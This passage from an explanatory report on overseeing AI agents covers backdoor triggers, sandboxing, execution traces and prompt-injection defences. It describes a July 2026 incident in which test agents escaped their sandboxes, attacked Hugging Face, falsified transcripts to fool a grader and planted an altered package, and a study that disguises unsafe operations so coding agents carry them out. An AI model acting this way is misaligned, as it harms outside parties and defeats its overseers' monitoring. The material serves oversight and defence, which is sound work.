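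The road tests and the code analysis complemented each other. The road tests required no theory about how the cheating worked, but their results left room for innocent explanations. The code analysis ruled those out by finding a stored copy of the official test, which has no legitimate use in controlling an engine. Without the road tests, nobody would have had much reason to search thousands of pages for it.

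### The chance of reaching a rare trigger

Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only when the software recognised a test, and they polluted on most journeys. This pattern was unusual, and it helped the investigators because almost any drive outside the standard tests could have revealed the pollution. Regulators missed it for years because they kept repeating the same few tests.

A backdoor usually works the other way round, by recognising a trigger instead of the test. If each random test has probability p of activating it, the chance that at least one of n independent tests does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is roughly n × p when n × p is much less than 1.

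Suppose the trigger is a single 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 18 quintillion. An overseer who tried a million random numbers every second for a year would have about a 1 in 585,000 chance of hitting the trigger. The overseer would need about 405,000 years to have an even chance.

Programs that behave differently under examination are common outside the car industry. Malicious software often waits before it acts or checks whether someone is analysing it. The xz backdoor made such a check.

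### Making hidden behaviour appear

The simplest response is for an overseer to run an agent's program with different dates, computer names, settings and kinds of input. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which commissioned the West Virginia study, describes a seven-step method of this kind for cars in *VW defeat devices*. Varied tests cost more and are harder to compare. Large differences can also appear without any evidence of cheating, as Vehicle C's results on hills show.

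An overseer can also make the test more realistic, so that the program can't recognise it. For an expense checker, this could mean a full copy of the company's database and a normal day's worth of claims. Building the copy takes work and may expose private data, and any missing detail could give the test away. If the test also uses the real payment system, it can do real damage. Measuring the program in actual use is more realistic still, but the program may do harm before anyone measures it. Volkswagen, for example, had been selling the cars for about five years when the West Virginia study appeared.

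Neither approach helps much with a 64-bit trigger. Coverage measurements can show that a branch has never run, and the overseer can then force it to run by overriding its condition. This reveals what the branch does, but not what triggers it. But forced runs can create situations that never occur in practice. For example, forcing a program past a check that prevents division by zero may cause a crash that no user would ever see. The number of paths through a program also grows quickly, since 30 independent yes-or-no branches allow more than a billion.

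Symbolic execution tries to work out the trigger itself. In place of an actual input, the analysis software uses a symbol, such as x, and records the conditions that x must meet to follow each path. A solver then looks for a value that meets them. Take this branch:

```python
if 3 * x + 7 == 3000000000000000001:
    delete_files()
```

Random tests would almost never reach the second line. A solver subtracts 7, divides by 3 and immediately finds the trigger, 999,999,999,999,999,998. Contag and colleagues mention symbolic execution as a way to confirm that a suspected piece of engine code really compares the distance with two limits.

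The method works best on small programs because every branch can double the number of paths, and a loop may add a new path for each pass. The analysis also needs a description of everything outside the program, such as files, sensors and other computers, and it can miss a trigger if that description is wrong. A solver cannot practically find a trigger behind a cryptographic hash.

### When the author recognises the test

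A language model can also recognise a test. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hidden tests in its reasoning on a SWE-bench Verified task, and it used this knowledge to guess what the tests required, not to hide anything. A single remark doesn't show how reliably models can distinguish an evaluation from real work.

Volkswagen's software could recognise only journeys that fitted its stored curves, and both the curves and the code that used them stayed in every car, where investigators could find them. A language model can recognise a test without a stored description of that test. It may use what it has learned to detect that a task seems artificial or comes from a well-known benchmark. No line of code contains the rule it uses, so an overseer cannot search for the rule as CurveDiff searched for curves. The model's chain of thought may mention that the task looks like a test, but it doesn't have to.

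An agent could therefore recognise the test before it writes any code. It could write an honest program when it suspects an evaluation and a dishonest one otherwise, so neither program would need to check whether it was being tested. Even a perfect review of the honest program would reveal nothing about the dishonest one, so an overseer also has to examine the programs the agent writes in its real work.

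## Sandboxes and execution traces: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

An overseer can examine the programs an agent writes in its real work by running them in a sandbox and recording what they do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and attacked another company, which put both safeguards under severe strain.

### Layers of isolation

A program can calculate by itself, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact another computer. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call. Most sandboxes work by restricting system calls or by handling them with something other than the host computer's kernel.

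| Layer | How it isolates a program | What the program still shares with the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process limits | Cap its memory and running time, and forbid some system calls | The kernel, and usually files and network |
| Container | Gives it a separate view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program answers most of its system calls | A small part of the kernel |
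| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Gives it a complete kernel of its own on simulated hardware | The physical machine and the software that simulates the hardware |

All the containers on a machine use the same kernel, so one flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container. Google built gVisor to reduce this risk without the overhead of a full virtual machine. Amazon built Firecracker to run lightweight virtual machines that start in a fraction of a second. Stronger isolation usually slows programs somewhat or uses more memory.

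No sandbox layer protects a service that the overseer deliberately lets the agents reach. If a thousand sandboxed agents install packages from the same server, they can affect one another through it, however well each sandbox isolates its program from the host.

### What a run can leave behind

Suppose an agent writes this script to report a month's expenses:

```python
claims = read_claims("march.csv")
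total = sum(c["amount"] for c in claims if c["approved"])
email("finance@example.com", total)
```

An overseer can record the run at several levels of detail.

| Record | What it shows here | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System calls | The script read `march.csv` and opened a network connection | Which claims it counted |
| Network traffic | It sent a small amount of data to a mail server | The content, if the connection is encrypted |
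| File changes | No file is different after the run | A file that a program creates and then deletes |
| Function calls | `email` received the finance address and the total | How the script arrived at the total |
| Variable values | Each claim, and the final value of `total` | Where a value came from |
| Data flow | The number in the email came from `march.csv` | Whether the number is right |

System calls are the best place to look for harm to the outside world, because a program can hardly cause any without them. But they reveal almost nothing about hidden computation. The repeated-squaring program, for example, can run for years and make only one noticeable system call, to print its answer.

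Software can also check a record against rules. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, list rules that an agent's event log could enforce, such as a ban on sending out anything derived from a confidential source. They warn that these checks miss any action the log wasn't designed to record. If the log records only reading and sending email, an agent could leak a password between those two steps without breaking a rule.

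Two logs of the same run can even record events in different orders. Suppose an agent locks a file and then hands the work to a second agent, which locks the file too. One log might record the first agent releasing the file before the second agent starts, while another records the release after the second agent finishes. Only the latter log would show a violation of a rule against locking a file that is already locked.

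### An interpreter that tracks where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks data flow while a program runs and can stop the program before a forbidden step. It protects agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the budget and explains that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The agent's program might be:

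```python
notes = read_file("meeting_notes.txt")
address = ask_model("Find Bob's email address: " + notes)
send_email(address, read_file("budget.xlsx"))
```

In CaMeL, the model that writes this program receives the user's request but not the notes. A separate model, which cannot use tools, reads the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes therefore cannot add a step to the program, but it could still make the second model return the attacker's address.

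To deal with this, CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it. The label on `address` shows that the address came from notes other people can edit. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow a file to go only to people who already have access to it. If the address fails this check, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

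Copying is not the only way for information to travel:

```python
day = "Monday" if salary > 100000 else "Tuesday"
send_email("sam@example.com", day)
```

Neither word comes from the salary file, but Sam learns something about the salary by seeing which word arrives. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the conditions they depend on, but the labels then spread further and block more harmless actions.

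On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. The design is a poor fit for some tasks. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the planning model has to read the email before it can plan the work.

CaMeL assumes that the model writing the program is honest and that only the data may be hostile. An overseer who doubts the model can still use an interpreter like CaMeL's, because it applies the policy no matter who wrote the program. But someone then has to write a policy strict enough to stop a program designed to get around it.

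### Replay, checkpoints and assertions

A deterministic program passes through the same states whenever it starts from the same inputs, so an overseer can replay it, stop it at any step and print any variable. The variables have definite roles in the source code, which makes them considerably easier to interpret than a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass. Researchers can record activations and often reproduce them, but they do not know what most of them represent.

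Reading a billion steps at one per second would take almost 32 years, so it is better to save checkpoints of the program's state at intervals and recompute the steps in between when needed. With a checkpoint every 100,000 passes, the earlier loop that squares `x` 5 million times needs only 50. To find `x` at pass 3,141,592, an overseer restarts from the checkpoint at pass 3,100,000 and waits about a hundredth of a second.

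Checkpoints don't tell the overseer where to look, but assertions can. An assertion is a condition that must hold at a certain point, and the program stops if it doesn't. Anthropic's program for checking travel budgets added up every expense it received. This line, run for each record `e`, would have stopped it at the first laptop:

```python
assert e["category"] == "travel" and e["status"] == "approved"
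```

The computer can check the condition a billion times without anyone reading a trace, but someone has to know the rule first, as with a specification.

Many agent programs are not deterministic, because they read the clock, use random numbers, contact other computers or call a language model. To replay them, the overseer has to log every outside input and supply it again at the same point. This reproduces the original run, but it can't show what would have happened if the program had sent a different request, because the log contains no reply to that request.

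### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The agent has to retrieve a string of text called a flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access, but the containers shared a server that supplied software packages.

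METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got past the barriers blocking internet access, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

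Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings two weeks earlier. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already exchanging messages through the package server, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the server, and investigators found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. More detailed traces would not have helped with the alert that staff investigated and dismissed.

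### How investigators reconstructed it

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not know who. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July while investigating a separate alert. It found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored with another company, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation. Investigators could identify the source of the attack from these records of files and network traffic, without any of the agents' reasoning.

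METR then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and full chains of thought. They could not replay the attack because OpenAI had locked away the research model and the outside systems had changed.

The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was lost when containers were reset.

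Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and its accounts tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository and labelled it "isolated diagnostics". GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

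### What the actions showed and what the reasoning added

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their logs, enough for a detailed account of what the agents did. The agents' motives were less clear. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's report, that the agents were searching the company's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. That is a natural interpretation, since the agents broke into the company and downloaded test data.

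The agents' reasoning suggests that their main motive was instead to learn how to fool an automated grader. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the specified vulnerability. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications closely, and many agents clearly wanted both. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as trying to find solutions online.

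The distinction affects the remedy. Moving the answers somewhere safer would do little to stop agents that want to deceive the grader.

The reasoning also showed that many agents understood they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The commands alone could not have shown this, because an agent that believed the attack was part of its assignment might have run the same ones. METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

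Some of the most informative events were actions that agents considered but did not take, which a network log does not record. One agent thought of emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative. It asked the other agents, one of them objected, and it dropped the idea.

### When the record itself is false

Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contain tool calls in which the recorded command or output differs from the actual one. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no delay.

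METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind and could see the agents preparing them in the transcripts, but it could not rule out subtler cases. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought, and in the "SPOOFTEST" case the agent openly celebrated in its reasoning that the trick had worked. Here the reasoning helped expose a false record of actions, whereas in the earlier experiment OpenAI's agent wrote innocent-looking reasoning while it altered a test.

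OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account, unless OpenAI means that no agent changed a log entry after the software wrote it. METR found no successful case of that either. But an unaltered log can still mislead a monitor if the output it recorded was false. An overseer therefore needs at least one record made outside the sandbox by software that the agent's program cannot reach.

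OpenAI has since required high-risk code to run in small virtual machines, added a second layer of network controls and extended its monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find when it made the estimate.

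### Testing agents by their effects

Researchers can use the same kinds of records to test agents before anything goes wrong. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether coding agents would carry out unsafe operations, such as deleting files, when a request presented them as routine software work. They used 30 operations for each of 25 kinds of risky situation, both as code for the agent to run and as descriptions in words.

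Each run took place in a new container. The researchers first asked for the operation directly, then placed it inside an ordinary-looking task, such as reproducing a crash. If the agent refused or failed, another model revised the request and tried again, within a fixed limit. A run counted as unsafe only if tool calls, traces or file changes proved that the operation had happened, regardless of what the agent said about it.

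On average, agents built on three research frameworks carried out 73.61% of the operations given as code and 53.93% of those given in words. According to the paper's detailed results, they carried out 44.36% and 28.02% when asked directly, so the disguise and repeated attempts added about 29 and 26 percentage points. The paper's comparison mislabels the direct-request figures as refusal rates. The actual refusal rates were about 34% for code and 52% for words.

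Two commercial agents, both running models that are now old, showed the same pattern. For operations given as code, the figure rose from 79.65% to 96.67% for Codex with GPT-5.1 and from 69.81% to 92.45% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The records also showed which agents refused and which tried and failed. Operations described in words succeeded less often, partly because weaker agents could not turn the description into working code. Counting only completed harm would have made this lack of skill look like caution.

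### Code that leaves the sandbox

Ge and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a few lines to a startup file. In their test, comparing the files reveals the change, and the container is temporary. If a developer copied the file to an ordinary computer, the added lines would run at every start with the developer's permissions.

A sandbox limits the harm a program can do during a trial run, but a harmless run does not show that the program is safe elsewhere. Outside the sandbox, it may have access to real customer data, a payment system or the open internet, and it may receive inputs that no trial included. It may also have behaved well in the trial because it detected the sandbox, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. An overseer can reduce these risks by keeping the program in a sandbox during real use and granting only the permissions its task requires.

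The overseer also has to check what a program leaves behind for others. During the July incident, agents placed an altered copy of test software on OpenAI's package server under a trusted name. Any other job that requested the software by that name could have run the altered copy, even if it had no contact with those agents. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.
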